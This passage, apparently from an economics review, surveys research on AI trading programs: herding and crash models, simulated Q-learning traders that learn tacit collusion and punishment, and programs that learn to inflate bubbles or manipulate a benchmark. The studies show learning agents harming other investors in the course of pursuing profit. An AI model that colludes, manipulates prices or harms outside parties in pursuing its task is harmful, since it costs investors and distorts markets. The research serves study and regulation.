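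More data would help, but only slowly. The strategy breaks even if the monthly chance of a payout is 1 in 150, and an investor would need about 37 years without a payout to be 95% confident that the true chance is lower. People who understand the strategy can do better by asking what would happen in a crash, since the contract makes the risk obvious even when the record doesn't show it. This is harder with a learned policy that takes on the same risk through thousands of small trades.

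### When many traders follow similar rules

A rule that protects one investor can hurt the market if thousands follow it. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) assumes that financial firms maximise profit subject to avoiding bankruptcy. The firms care about profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day they care about survival, and each has to choose between running (selling risky assets and calling in loans) and staying.

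Danielsson and Uthemann argue in words, without a formula, but the choice comes down to a simple comparison. If p is the probability of a crisis, a program should run when

p × loss from staying in a crisis > (1 − p) × loss from selling needlessly

If staying through a crisis loses 50 and selling loses 2, the program should sell once the probability of a crisis, p, is above about 4%. Leverage lowers this threshold because a leveraged firm loses more of its own capital if it stays. If staying loses 200, for example, the threshold is about 1%. Each program that sells also pushes prices down, which makes a crisis more likely for the others and can lead them to sell too.

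Shared data and speed add to the danger. A few large companies supply most financial data and analysis, so programs are likely to detect the same threat at the same time. The first to sell gets the best price, so every program has an incentive to sell quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that crises which used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. Speed can also stabilise a market, because programs that classify a shock as minor buy quickly and stop the fall. The overall prediction is calmer ordinary days and worse crises. Programs have little data on those crises to learn from, since a typical developed country has a systemic crisis only about one year in 43.

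To reduce the risk, Danielsson and Uthemann want regulators to run their own AI systems and connect them to those of private firms, so that a regulator can ask how each firm's system would react to a given shock. Firms might answer strategically, for instance by predicting disaster unless the central bank helps them. Another proposal is for central banks to commit in advance to step in automatically at set triggers. If a central bank has committed to act once prices fall by a certain amount, strategies that pay off only in a deeper fall become less attractive. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that kill switches would work, because other systems may depend on the one that is switched off.

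A formal model by Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, concludes that fragility grows faster than the use of AI. It has one risky asset, a market maker who sets the price from the flow of orders, and AI traders whose errors are partly the same. Its central assumption is that wrong prices change what the asset is really worth, for example because a company with a falling share price has to pay more to borrow. The strength of the feedback is

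r = φρβ / λ′

where φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is the similarity of their signals, β is the effect of a wrong price on the asset's real value, and λ′ is the effect of orders on the price. Losses in extreme events grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). With φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, Meng and Chen estimate that AI makes these losses 18–54% larger.

If λ′ is 0.5, in the middle of the implied range, doubling the AI share from 0.35 to 0.70 raises the extra loss from 13% to 31%. In the model, λ′ also falls as more investors use AI. If it fell to 0.4, the extra loss would be 42%.

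This last step is doubtful. A lower λ′ means that orders move the price less, which normally indicates a deeper and safer market. Meng and Chen define price impact as the inverse of market depth, yet they describe its fall as a loss of depth. The estimate of β is also uncertain because it is based on how long prices stay away from estimates of companies' value, and investors who learn slowly would produce the same pattern.

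The part of Meng and Chen's model most relevant to slow damage is the loss of human skill. Managers who rely on AI get less practice, so their judgement gets worse and the AI looks better by comparison. In the simulations, the market took about eight years to move from diverse strategies to shared AI, and more than fifteen to move back after the pressure to conform had gone. The most effective single measure was capping the weight of AI output in each decision at 70%, which reduced volatility by 26%. Requiring more diverse models helped modestly. Slowing trade backfired because fast traders withdrew and slower ones could not fill the gap.

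Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, comes to different conclusions about both growth and diversity. This model covers automated accounts that manage the savings of ordinary clients, using a few AI providers. In the standard case the accounts hold 5% of the market. Half of them cut their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve them after losing 15%. In a simplified version, an initial price fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), with

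κ = πελα / D

Here α is the accounts' share of the market, π is the part of their money that follows an automatic selling rule, ε is how much the rule sells for a given fall, λ is the price impact of a sale, and D is the depth of the market. A fall of 2% becomes 4% if κ is 0.5 and 10% if κ is 0.8.

The full simulation uses the past returns of 20 large US companies and a more realistic price impact, in which an order four times as large moves the price only twice as much. This limits cascades. Kohli finds that in the worst 1% of cases, the accounts' own trading lowered prices over five days by 0.62% when the accounts held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%, so the fall grew roughly with the square root of their share.

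Spreading clients over ten equally large AI providers had no measurable effect on these market-wide falls. Different opinions mostly led the accounts to move money from one company's shares to another's. The market-wide selling came from the risk rules, which responded to the same volatility whatever model an account used. Varying the settings of these rules reduced the extreme falls by 52%, and spreading each trade over five days reduced them by 24%. Combining both changes with a cap on the accounts' total trading in times of stress reduced the falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Using more providers did limit the effect of a single provider's errors. False news pushed the market down by 1.05% when it reached a provider serving 80% of accounts, compared with 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers.

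The two models disagree about diversity partly because Meng and Chen's has only one asset, so traders who share an opinion about it have to buy or sell the whole market. Kohli's model has 20 companies, so traders can sell one and buy another. Having several companies is closer to a real stock market, although traders who were all pessimistic about every company would still sell the whole market. The disagreement about growth depends on price impact and on whether wrong prices damage the real economy, an effect Kohli's model leaves out.

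Kohli's results point to sudden harm more than to harm that accumulates. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with accounts holding 10% of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the longer declines of 2008 and 2022, the accounts did not deepen the low point, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. But the exposure builds up over years and is hard to see. Even when the accounts held 15% of the market, annual volatility rose only from 19.5% to 19.7%. Quantitative funds with similar positions also gave little warning before they all sold at once in August 2007.

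### What capital, competition and owners can prevent

Defenders of the bounded view can reply that these models leave out much of what constrains a real trader, such as limited capital. The insurance seller must be able to pay 150, and it has only a 30% chance of going ten years without having to. A trader that tries to move prices pushes them up as it buys and down as it later sells, so it loses money unless others follow. A program that keeps making such mistakes loses capital and, with it, influence on the market.

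Competition undercuts expensive market makers, and it also works against other profitable strategies. If a program spends money today to raise tomorrow's price, anyone who spots the pattern can sell first. Crowding should also correct itself to some extent, because a popular trade earns less for each trader, and investors with spare cash can buy cheaply from those who are forced to sell. Kohli's model has no such investors. Kohli accepts that they could soften price falls, though they could also worsen them by selling before the accounts do.

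Owners lose their own money when a program fails, so they have a reason to set limits and test for crashes. They don't need to foresee every strategy, because a cap on losses stops a bad strategy regardless of why it loses money.

Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, provide some theoretical support. In their model, many well-informed, risk-averse investors trade one asset with a Q-learning program. Good returns raise the program's estimate of the benefit of buying, so good news about the asset makes it buy more, which pushes the price up further. The volatility of the price is

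volatility = volatility without the program / (1 − 2αΠ′)

where α is the program's learning rate and Π′ is how much the price rises when the program's estimate does. If 2αΠ′ is 0.25, volatility is a third higher. The faster the program learns and the larger it is, the more volatile the price.

The program is a naive learner, and in the basic version it loses money to the other investors on average because they can predict what it will do. Its trading makes prices more volatile, but they are still better off with it in the market. This is the most favourable case for the view that human-set objectives bound the damage.

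Banerjee and Szydlowski then give the investors risks of their own to hedge. In their main example, three-quarters of investors hedge by selling the asset and a quarter by buying it. The excess of sellers lowers the price, and the program learns that buying is profitable. It now makes money, and the sellers get a better price. The other buyers lose because they have to compete with the program. On average, investors gain as the program's share of the market grows, even though prices become more volatile. In this model, a regulator who banned the program would reduce the price swings that central bankers often warn trading algorithms could amplify, but would make the average investor worse off.

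The result shows that volatility can rise without reducing welfare, but not that this is usual. The gain comes from a numerical example in which many investors have a strong need to hedge, most of them in the same direction. The investors also understand the program almost perfectly, since they can work out its settings from prices. There is only one program, so it can't collude with others or crowd into the same trades, and nobody outside the market can be harmed.

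### Losses that fall on other people

Capital and ownership limit harm best when the people who control a program also bear its losses. Borrowing weakens that link. If a fund invests $10 of its own and $90 it has borrowed, and its investments fall 20%, it loses $20. The owners lose their $10, and the lenders lose the other $10. A cap on the owners' losses doesn't cap the total. Lenders can protect themselves by demanding more collateral when prices fall, but this may force the fund to sell, pushing prices down for everyone else who holds the same assets.

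Competition can stop a trader from overcharging its customers if its rivals really compete. It is much less useful against hidden risk, because it can reward funds for taking that risk. A fund that refuses to sell crash insurance will look worse than its competitors in most three-year periods and may lose its clients before a crash justifies its caution. The same pressure discourages a fund from leaving a crowded trade early.

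Some of the people who lose aren't in the market. A company may have to pay more for capital because its share price is too low, and its workers may lose their jobs in a credit crisis. Taxpayers may bear the cost if a central bank loses money supporting the market. None of them can take their business to another trader, and their losses don't appear in any trading firm's accounts.

An operator could put some of these costs into the objective, for example by charging each program for the price movements it causes. But a firm that did so alone would earn less than its rivals, and investors comparing returns would see only the lower profit. A regulator could impose the charge on every firm, but it would first have to estimate the cost, and the available models differ even on whether doubling the use of AI more than doubles the risk.

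## Simulated markets: learning traders that stop competing

Competition among traders protects other investors, but programs that learn by trial and error may stop competing. The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two Q-learning programs acted as sellers, setting prices for rival goods in a simulated market. Each program's objective was its own profit, and it observed only the prices that both had charged in the previous period.

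To measure collusion, they compared the programs' profit with two benchmarks:

collusion measure = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what each seller earns when both set the price that is best for the current period only. Cartel profit is what each earns when they set prices together, as a monopoly would. If each seller would earn $100 under competition and $140 in a cartel, and each program earns $130, the measure is (130 − 100)/(140 − 100) = 0.75.

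The programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. If one program cut its price, the other cut its price too for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices. In about half of the runs with typical settings, each program's strategy was the best possible response to its rival's. On average, the programs missed only about 0.2% of the payoff they could have had, so they had not overlooked an easy profit.

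Lowering the discount factor γ removed most of the collusion. At a γ of 0.35, the measure fell from over 0.8 to 0.16. This was close to full competition, because the programs could choose only from 15 fixed prices, and rounding the competitive price up to the next one would by itself give about 0.12. At even lower values of γ, the measure rose slightly. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower γ also changes how quickly new experience replaces old, which can make the programs learn worse.

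### A market with informed traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines the question in a simulated financial market. In each period, people and programs trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option that is about to expire. Its value is random, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

Two Q-learning programs play the informed traders, who know the asset's value before they trade. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to that value, such as a need for cash. Uninformed investors buy more the further the price falls below the average value and sell when it rises above it. They could represent pension funds hedging a risk or small investors following chart patterns. A market maker sees the combined order of the informed and noise traders but can't tell them apart. It uses what it has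 learned from the last 10,000 periods to set a price that keeps its inventory small and stays close to the asset's value.

An informed trader's difficulty is that its own orders move the price. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each unit the informed traders buy raises the price by $1. If both buy 4 units, the price rises by $8 and each earns 4 × $4 = $16. If both buy 3 units, the price rises by only $6 and each earns 3 × $6 = $18. One trader's profit in each case is:

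| | Rival buys 3 | Rival buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 3 | $18 | $15 |
| Buys 4 | $20 | $16 |

Each trader earns more by buying 4 than by buying 3, whatever its rival does, so competing traders both buy 4. A cartel would have each buy 3. The proportions come from Dou and colleagues' formulas for a market with many uninformed investors.

Each program chooses among 15 order sizes based on the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. It learns by standard Q-learning, with a weight of 0.01 on new experience (α) and a discount factor of 0.95 (γ).

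The programs choose at random at first and then less and less often, but each tries every order size at random about 1.3 million times. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times and ended a run once no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. Runs lasted between 20 million and about 50 billion periods.

With little noise trading, the programs reached about 0.75 on the collusion measure and earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. In the example, this corresponds to each trader buying 3.5 units and earning $17.50. Collusion was weaker at intermediate levels of noise and strong again at high levels. The programs limited their trading for different reasons at low and high noise.

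### Punishment through the price

When there is little noise, the price shows how much the informed traders bought. In the example, a rise of $6 means both held back, and a rise of $7 means one of them didn't. A program that remembers the last price can therefore act differently after a small rise than after a large one, even though it has no model of a rival.

Dou and colleagues explain how the programs learn to use this information. While both programs choose at random, large orders earn more on average ($18 against $16.50 in the example), so both learn to place large orders in every situation. As the random choices become rare, both keep pushing the price far and earn only $16, and their estimates of what they can earn after a large price move settle at that level.

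Occasionally the price has moved only a little. A large order then leads back to the low-profit situation, so the programs gradually lower their estimate for large orders. They hardly ever place small orders, so their estimate for those stays where the early random trading left it. Eventually the estimate for large orders falls below the estimate for small ones, and both programs switch to small orders. They now earn $18, which raises their estimate for small orders and makes the habit stable.

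But they still place large orders after a large price move. Economists call this response punishment, because it makes departing from the small orders unprofitable. A trader that buys 4 while its rival buys 3 gains $2 today. If both buy 4 for the next two periods, it loses $2 in each. With a γ of 0.95, the loss counts as 0.95 × 2 + 0.95² × 2 = $3.70, which is more than the gain. With a γ of 0.5, it counts as only $1.50, so the larger order would be profitable.

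Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with programs that had finished training. They added an unexpected noise order that pushed the price against the programs. When the order was 0.25% of the size of a typical informed order, the programs didn't react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount each time, as they would with a fixed trigger. The researchers also forced one program to place a larger order for one period. It gained at its rival's expense, but then both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. Finally, programs trained without access to the previous price never learned to punish, and the collusion measure fell to zero.

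### Caution learned from bad luck

When there is a lot of noise trading, a program can infer almost nothing about a rival's actions from the last price. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively, it earned more and its rival did not respond. The programs had failed to learn that competing would be more profitable, even though nothing was stopping them from doing so.

The cause is that a program stops testing an action once the action looks bad. Suppose its estimate is 340 for a large order and 338 for a small one. It places the large order, and by chance the noise traders buy heavily in the same period, which raises the price and causes a loss of 500. With these values of α and γ, the new estimate is

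0.99 × 340 + 0.01 × (−500 + 0.95 × 340) = 334.8

The small order now looks better, so the program switches to it and the estimate for the large order stays at 334.8. If the program had instead made a lucky profit of 500, the estimate would have risen to 344.8. It would then have kept placing large orders, and further experience would have brought the estimate back down. An estimate lowered by bad luck may never be corrected, because the program may stop placing the orders that would correct it. This affects large orders most because the same price swing costs more on 4 units than on 3.

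Random trials could correct the error, but in a noisy market they are often misleading too, and they eventually stop. The same thing happens when there is very little noise trading and there are few uninformed investors. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders have to keep their orders small to hide among the noise traders, so traders can learn too little from prices for punishment to work.

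Dou and colleagues call collusion by punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion by learned caution "artificial stupidity". They varied the discount factor γ from 0.05 to 0.95. Collusion increased with γ in markets with little noise, as expected when punishment sustains it, but γ made almost no difference in markets with a lot of noise. An operator can therefore shorten a program's horizon to weaken collusion by punishment, but a program that gives almost no weight to later periods can still learn to be too cautious.

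### What other investors lose

In the simulation with little noise, each informed program earned about 54 per period, and the uninformed investors lost about 108. Most of that loss is the normal cost of trading with someone better informed. If collusion raised profits by 10%, each program would have earned about 49 by competing, so collusion cost the uninformed investors about 10 of the 108.

With more noise, the programs still earned 54 each, but 20 of their combined 108 came from noise traders and 88 from uninformed investors. With even more noise, the uninformed investors gained about 16 and the noise traders lost about 125. Who loses money to the programs therefore depends on the market.

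Collusion also makes prices less accurate. In the example, collusion at a level of 0.75 moves the price $7 instead of $8 towards the asset's value, so the error is $5 instead of $4. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by how much informed orders vary compared with noise orders, and liquidity by how little a random order changes the market maker's inventory. For a market with little noise, their formulas imply that this level of collusion makes prices about 23% less informative and the market about 30% less liquid than under competition.

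Dou and colleagues increased the number of informed programs from two to nine. With little noise, the collusion measure fell once there were four or more programs, but with a lot of noise it rose, although their theory predicts a fall. Prices became more accurate in both cases, so other investors can benefit from extra competitors even when the programs' profits remain above the competitive level.

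### Programs that sell a large order

Similar behaviour appears among execution programs, which have no private information about an asset's value. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026; first posted in 2024) simulates two programs that each sell 100 shares of the same company in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price, and part of the fall is permanent. Each program does better by selling before the other has pushed the price down, so competing programs sell too much at the start. Both would lose less if each sold ten shares per step.

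The programs used a form of Q-learning in which neural networks replace the table of estimates. Each program observed the time, the last price and its own remaining shares, but not the other's orders. With almost no random price movement, most pairs had lower costs than in competition, and many came close to the cooperative minimum. With moderate random movement, only about half did. In the other pairs, one program sold quickly and at low cost at the expense of its slower rival.

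During training, the programs' random trials centred on selling evenly, which could have pushed them towards cooperation. Lillo and Macrì repeated the experiment with trials centred on the competitive schedule, and the programs still moved towards even selling. But when one program always followed the competitive schedule, the other learned to compete too. Lillo and Macrì found no direct evidence of punishment and did not call the result collusion. Others in the market could still lose, because the price is slower to reflect how much the programs have to sell when both spread out their sales.

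In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (May 2026) found that costs below the competitive level became much more common in this game, and lasted longer, when the programs could use recent prices and their own past orders. This fits with punishment, which requires some memory of what happened before.

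In October, the same researchers tested directly for punishment (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*). They trained ten pairs of programs for 40,000 rounds each with another deep-learning method, and all ten pairs had costs below the competitive level. They then trained a new program against a fixed copy of the learned schedule to find out how a trader could profit by departing from it. Finally, they forced one member of each original pair to make the new program's first trade and let both members continue as usual.

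The other program sold more than usual over the next four steps, which lowered the price while the first still had shares to sell. In all 10,000 comparisons, the first program lost more from this than it had gained. The objective covered only the ten steps of a single order, and the programs' memory was reset after each round, so the punishment took place within one order. If each order takes a day, a one-day horizon is enough for this kind of punishment.

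The punishing program did not always choose the best schedule for itself. The researchers found others that would have given it a higher payoff while hurting its rival less. It is simpler to explain this by the program's lack of recent practice than by a goal of its own to impose losses. The kind of departure it was punishing had become rare late in training, and the researchers had switched off learning for the test, so the program may just have repeated an imperfect habit.

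It is doubtful whether this punishment would work in a real market. The extra sales were at most about a tenth of a share per step, on an order of 100 shares. In the simulation, selling a tenth of a share permanently moves the price by a hundredth of a cent. The programs could detect such a small change because the price had almost no random movement. In Lillo and Macrì's noisiest market, the typical random movement was a cent per step, a hundred times larger. Koulouris and Campajola tested only two programs and one kind of departure, and they propose testing stronger noise and more traders next.

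### Collusion or a fault of learning

The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as a scheme that rewards firms for keeping to a price above the competitive level and punishes them for departing from it. Under this definition, caution learned from bad luck isn't collusion. Dou and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires only that traders earn more than they would in competition and that each could gain in the short run by trading differently at the others' expense. The choice of definition matters to a court, but it doesn't change how much an investor loses by getting a worse price.

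The dispute also affects how long the harm is likely to last, because better training might fix a fault in learning. Calvano and colleagues raised this problem with an earlier study by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak. The programs in that study restricted output, and did so even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. Such programs can't sustain a punishment scheme, so they had probably just learned badly.

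Lillo and Macrì summarise several papers that extend this criticism. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attributed apparent collusion to incomplete exploration. With Nikolay Tchakarov, they later found that simple Q-learning programs ended up cooperating when they explored too little, while more sophisticated programs did not collude. Lambin also argued that even apparent punishment can be a side effect of programs experimenting at the same time and updating their estimates slowly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to another group of critics in *Algorithmic Collusion*. They maintained that programs which explore at random learn genuine collusion, and that the critics' programs had explored mechanically.

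Dou and colleagues' own results support the critics when there is a lot of noise. They lowered α so that one bad experience had less effect on what the programs learned. When both programs used an α of 0.001, the collusion measure fell to between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with about 0.8 when both used 0.1. A firm also has a strong reason to lower α. When a program with a lower α faced one with a higher α, it scored about 1.2, which is more than its share of a cartel's profit, while the other scored about 0.1.

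Dou and colleagues doubt that such competition would end the collusion. When they let the programs choose their own α as well as their orders, both settled on high values, so they kept learning imprecisely and stayed profitable. In a trading firm, however, engineers usually choose α, and an engineer who saw these results would lower it if the firm could afford the longer training.

This explanation works less well for collusion by punishment. Programs that lose their memory of prices stop colluding, and a program that departs from the pattern loses money, so the high profits don't come from ignoring a better option. But this kind of collusion depends on the settings. With little noise, the measure ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across the combinations of α and exploration that Dou and colleagues tried.

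The evidence from deep learning is mixed. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov's more sophisticated programs competed, but the programs in the execution games, which also used neural networks, did not. Koulouris and Campajola checked whether their programs had explored enough. During training, each program tried orders above and below the competitive size at every step where it had a choice, and the costs of all ten pairs repeatedly came close to the competitive level. Greater sophistication therefore doesn't guarantee competition, though the two groups of programs played different games.

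### From the simulator to a real market

In workshop slides that share the title of the paper they discuss, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang questions whether anyone would train a trading program for so long. Learning in a live market is expensive, conditions change, and there may not be enough data. If the asset is an option that expires each day, 20 million periods would take about 79,000 years. The execution programs needed far less training, but 5,000 rounds at one order a day would still take about 20 years.

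A firm can avoid the wait by training its program in a simulator. Dou and colleagues completed all 1,000 runs of an experiment in at most six hours. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people could hand pricing decisions to a program, which had finished learning beforehand to avoid the wait. The paper also cites a survey in which 27% of pricing-software companies described their algorithms as self-learning. A firm could even write the punishment rule by hand, without any learning.

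The programs in these experiments trained with the same rivals they later faced, whereas two banks using simulators would normally train their programs separately. One bank's program might respond to a price rise by punishing its rival while the other's treats the rise as noise, and the collusion could then fail. Using the same supplier would make the programs more alike. Dou and colleagues say that similar algorithms help collusion, although their programs also colluded when their learning rates differed.

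Changing conditions may be less of an obstacle than Yang suggests. Lillo and Macrì trained programs with almost no price noise and tested them with a lot of it, then did the reverse. In both cases the programs mostly kept the habits they had learned in training, and most pairs still had costs below the competitive level. But the researchers changed only the noise, while in a real market the participants and how strongly prices respond to orders can also change.

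Goldstein argues that results from simulated markets should carry over to real ones more easily than results from experiments on people, because programs don't change their behavior when they are observed in a laboratory. That doesn't make the simulated market realistic. Dou and colleagues describe their experiments as a qualitative proof of concept, so the 10% rise in profits is not an estimate for any real market.

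Yang also points out that in other studies, Q-learning programs avoid risky choices. Simulated market makers, for example, fail to undercut each other's prices, which is bad for customers. But in Yang's own simulation of currency attacks, programs joined an attack less often, which prevented crises. The same caution can therefore make ordinary trading more expensive while protecting a market from some kinds of panic.

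### How much the objective controls

The programs in these experiments stopped competing even though their only objective was to increase their own profit or reduce their trading costs. With collusion by punishment, each program serves its operator well, since a larger order would soon cost the operator money. With learned caution, each program earns its operator less than it could, but still more than it would in competition. An operator who checked only whether the program was making money within its limits would see no problem in either case.

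Hiding the previous price, making programs learn more carefully and shortening their horizon all reduced collusion in the simulations. The first two leave the objective unchanged, but whether an operator would adopt any of the three depends on the market. In a noisy market, a firm can gain by training its program more carefully than its rivals do, so competition between firms could gradually end this kind of collusion. Where prices are clear enough for punishment to work, a firm whose program starts competing again will earn less once the others respond. The collusion can then continue at other investors' expense for as long as the operators leave the programs as they are.

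## Simulated markets: learning traders that manipulate prices

Programs that collude hold back from trading, but a learning program can also profit by trading more than its information justifies, so that the price overshoots and other investors pay too much. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, presents joint work with Goldstein and Yan Ji in which several programs learned to do this together. This is the most relevant of the simulations to the question of long-horizon damage because its programs plan, choosing today's order by anticipating how it will change the situations in which they trade later.

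The market has three kinds of investor. Positive-feedback investors buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Arbitrageurs bet that the price will return to what the asset is worth, but they face constraints such as limited capital. The programs play the third kind, a few speculators who have information about the asset's value and are large enough to move the price.

The idea that speculators might feed a trend is older than learning programs. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, showed that well-informed speculators may buy early because they expect trend followers to buy later. In the simplest version of the model,

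price rise = value of the good news / (1 − f)

where f is how strongly trend followers react to a past price rise, relative to how strongly everyone else reacts to a wrong price. If f is 0.5, good news worth $10 raises the price by $20 before it falls back. Those speculators are small and numerous, and each simply takes the price as given. They need no coordination, but they also compete away much of the profit. Dou's speculators are few, so they can gain by acting together.

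*Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2012) generalises the 1990 model and shows that it also includes a case where speculators stabilise prices, even with a single piece of news.

### One bubble from good news to crash

A made-up example with the same three kinds of investor shows how a bubble can be profitable. Good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. Trend followers hold 8 shares for every $1 the price rose in the previous period, and they sell short (sell borrowed shares) after a fall. Each share that speculators or trend followers hold pushes the price another $0.10 above the asset's value. This effect would be smaller if the arbitrageurs had more capital to bet against the bubble.

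| Period | Value | Speculators hold | Trend followers hold | Price | Price without speculators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $110 | 100 | 0 | $120 | $110 |
| 2 | $110 | 0 | 160 | $126 | $118 |
| 3 | $110 | 0 | 48 | $115 | $116 |
| 4 | $110 | 0 | −90 | $101 | $109 |

When the news arrives, the speculators buy 100 shares and drive the price to $120, $10 above the asset's value. The trend followers see a rise of $20 instead of $10, so they buy twice as many shares as they otherwise would. The speculators sell to them at $126 and make $600. The price then falls because the trend has ended. The followers sell, which pushes the price below the asset's value before it settles.

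By period 3, the trend followers have lost about $1,800 on their shares. They would have lost about $130 if the speculators had stayed out. Their loss is three times the speculators' profit, because anyone else who sold at the inflated price also gains.

The speculators' profit depends on the other investors. If the trend followers held only 2 shares per dollar, the price in period 2 would be $114 and the speculators would lose $600. If the arbitrageurs had twice the capital, so that each share moved the price by $0.05, the speculators would make only $100. Consistent with this, Dou reports that the simulated programs settle on destabilising strategies when trend following is strong. The programs also exploit bad news, pushing the price too low and profiting from the recovery.

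Goldstein says that when the asset's value rises in the simulations, the programs typically buy together and push the price above the new value, then sell their holdings until the price returns to it. They profit from both the rise and the fall in price.

One such bubble is brief, but a series of them could cause slow damage. Trend followers would lose a little money each time, and companies would often raise money at the wrong price. A bubble could last minutes or months, depending on how quickly trend followers react.

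### What planning adds to trial and error

The programs in the collusion experiments used what Goldstein calls reactive Q-learning, which only adjusts a program's estimates to past outcomes. Goldstein calls the newer method "coupled Q-learning" or AI planning, and says it gives the program some structure for anticipating later events. Reactive programs in the same market did not produce the pattern of pumping and unwinding.

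In principle, a reactive program could learn this strategy. The Q-learning formula includes the value of the next situation, so a program can work backwards. It first learns that selling at the peak is profitable, then that holding shares just before the peak is valuable, and finally that overpaying for them at the start is worthwhile. But random trading rarely leads to these situations. With 15 order sizes each, two programs can place 225 different pairs of orders in one period and about 2.6 billion different sequences over four periods. A program that can predict how the trend followers will respond to a price rise doesn't have to find the right sequence by chance.

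Yang's simulation of currency attacks suggests that reactive programs have difficulty acting together. Speculators in the simulation profit from betting against a currency only if enough of them do it at once. When everybody knows the state of the economy, an attack can succeed or fail depending only on what each speculator expects of the others. If each speculator instead has a slightly inaccurate private signal, economic theory predicts that each will attack once its signal passes a certain threshold, and people in laboratory experiments roughly do so. The Q-learning programs attacked less often, probably because a failed attack lowers a program's estimate of the value of attacking, while staying out loses no money and so never lowers its estimate of the value of staying out.

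Although both sets of programs had profit as their objective, Yang's made the market calmer and Dou's made it less stable. The difference in planning is a plausible reason, but the two markets also differ in other ways, so only the comparison within Dou's market isolates the effect of planning.

### Why the coordination should fail, and how it survives

According to Dou, speculators who want to create a bubble together face two obstacles. The first is time inconsistency, meaning that a plan which suits everyone at the start no longer suits them once the bubble is large. Suppose two speculators each hold 100 shares that they bought at $120. The price has reached $130, and the plan is for both to sell gradually while trend followers are still buying. One speculator's profit might be:

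| | Rival sells gradually | Rival sells at once |
|---|---|---|
| Sells gradually | $800 | −$600 |
| Sells at once | $1,000 | $200 |

Selling at once is better for each trader whatever the rival does, so both would sell at once and earn $200 instead of $800. If both expect this, the bubble may not be worth starting.

The threat of punishment is the usual way to deter early selling. If a speculator sells early, the price drops faster than planned, and the rival can respond by selling at once in the next bubble. The early seller gains $200 now but loses $600 later. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, the threat deters early selling if the next bubble comes within 21 periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, it does so only if the next bubble comes in the very next period. An operator who shortened the programs' horizon would therefore make this kind of manipulation harder to sustain, as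 with collusion enforced by punishment.

The second obstacle is that punishment is weak without a large bubble. If one speculator doesn't buy after the good news, the price stays close to the asset's value. The rival can't hurt that speculator, who owns no overpriced shares that could lose value, by dumping its own.

The programs overcame both obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. In the collusion experiments, the programs needed only one trigger, a large price move that set off aggressive trading. Goldstein says the new rules resemble that one but need more parts because the behaviour is more complex. For instance, a program might keep buying only if the price has risen as far as expected, sell gradually only if the price hasn't dropped too soon, and join the next bubble only if the last one went to plan. The programs found their rules without communicating. Dou and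 colleagues also show mathematically that such coordination can be stable, which makes it less likely that the simulated bubbles result only from faulty learning.

The programs need no goal of their own to do any of this, because they pursue their operators' profit over the horizon they were given. The main constraints on them are other investors' money and their operators' position limits. In the bubble example, the price would peak at $118 without the speculators and at $126 with them. Capping their combined holdings at 50 shares would lower the peak to $122, but it would also cut their profit from $600 to $350, so their operators would have little reason to choose it. A limit on losses would have no effect, because the speculators' position never shows a loss at market prices.

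### Programs that manipulate alone

A single learning trader doesn't have to coordinate with others. Several researchers have examined whether one can manipulate a market, but they differ in how much of the method they gave it in advance.

In 2015, Enrique Martínez-Miranda and colleagues used a learning program to study spoofing, in which a trader places fake orders, and pinging, in which a trader sends small orders to detect large hidden ones. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) point out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that Martínez-Miranda's team had defined the honest and manipulative actions beforehand. The program learned only when each was worthwhile, given the trading costs, the penalties and the market's liquidity. The experiment can therefore help a regulator set a fine, but it can't show that a program would discover spoofing on its own.

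*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, which Wellman co-wrote, describes a simulated trader that was given a motive to manipulate prices but no method for doing so. A benchmark is a reference price, often an average of recent trades, that determines the payout of other contracts. The trader held such contracts and learned, through deep reinforcement learning, to trade in a way that moved the benchmark in its favour. It earned less from its trades but more than made up for this on the contracts, at the expense of whoever held the other side.

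Suppose a program loses $60 on trades that move a benchmark by one cent, while its firm holds contracts that gain $100 from that move. The program will make these trades if its objective is the firm's total profit, but not if its objective is only the profit on its own trades. In this case, the operator's choice of objective limits the harm.

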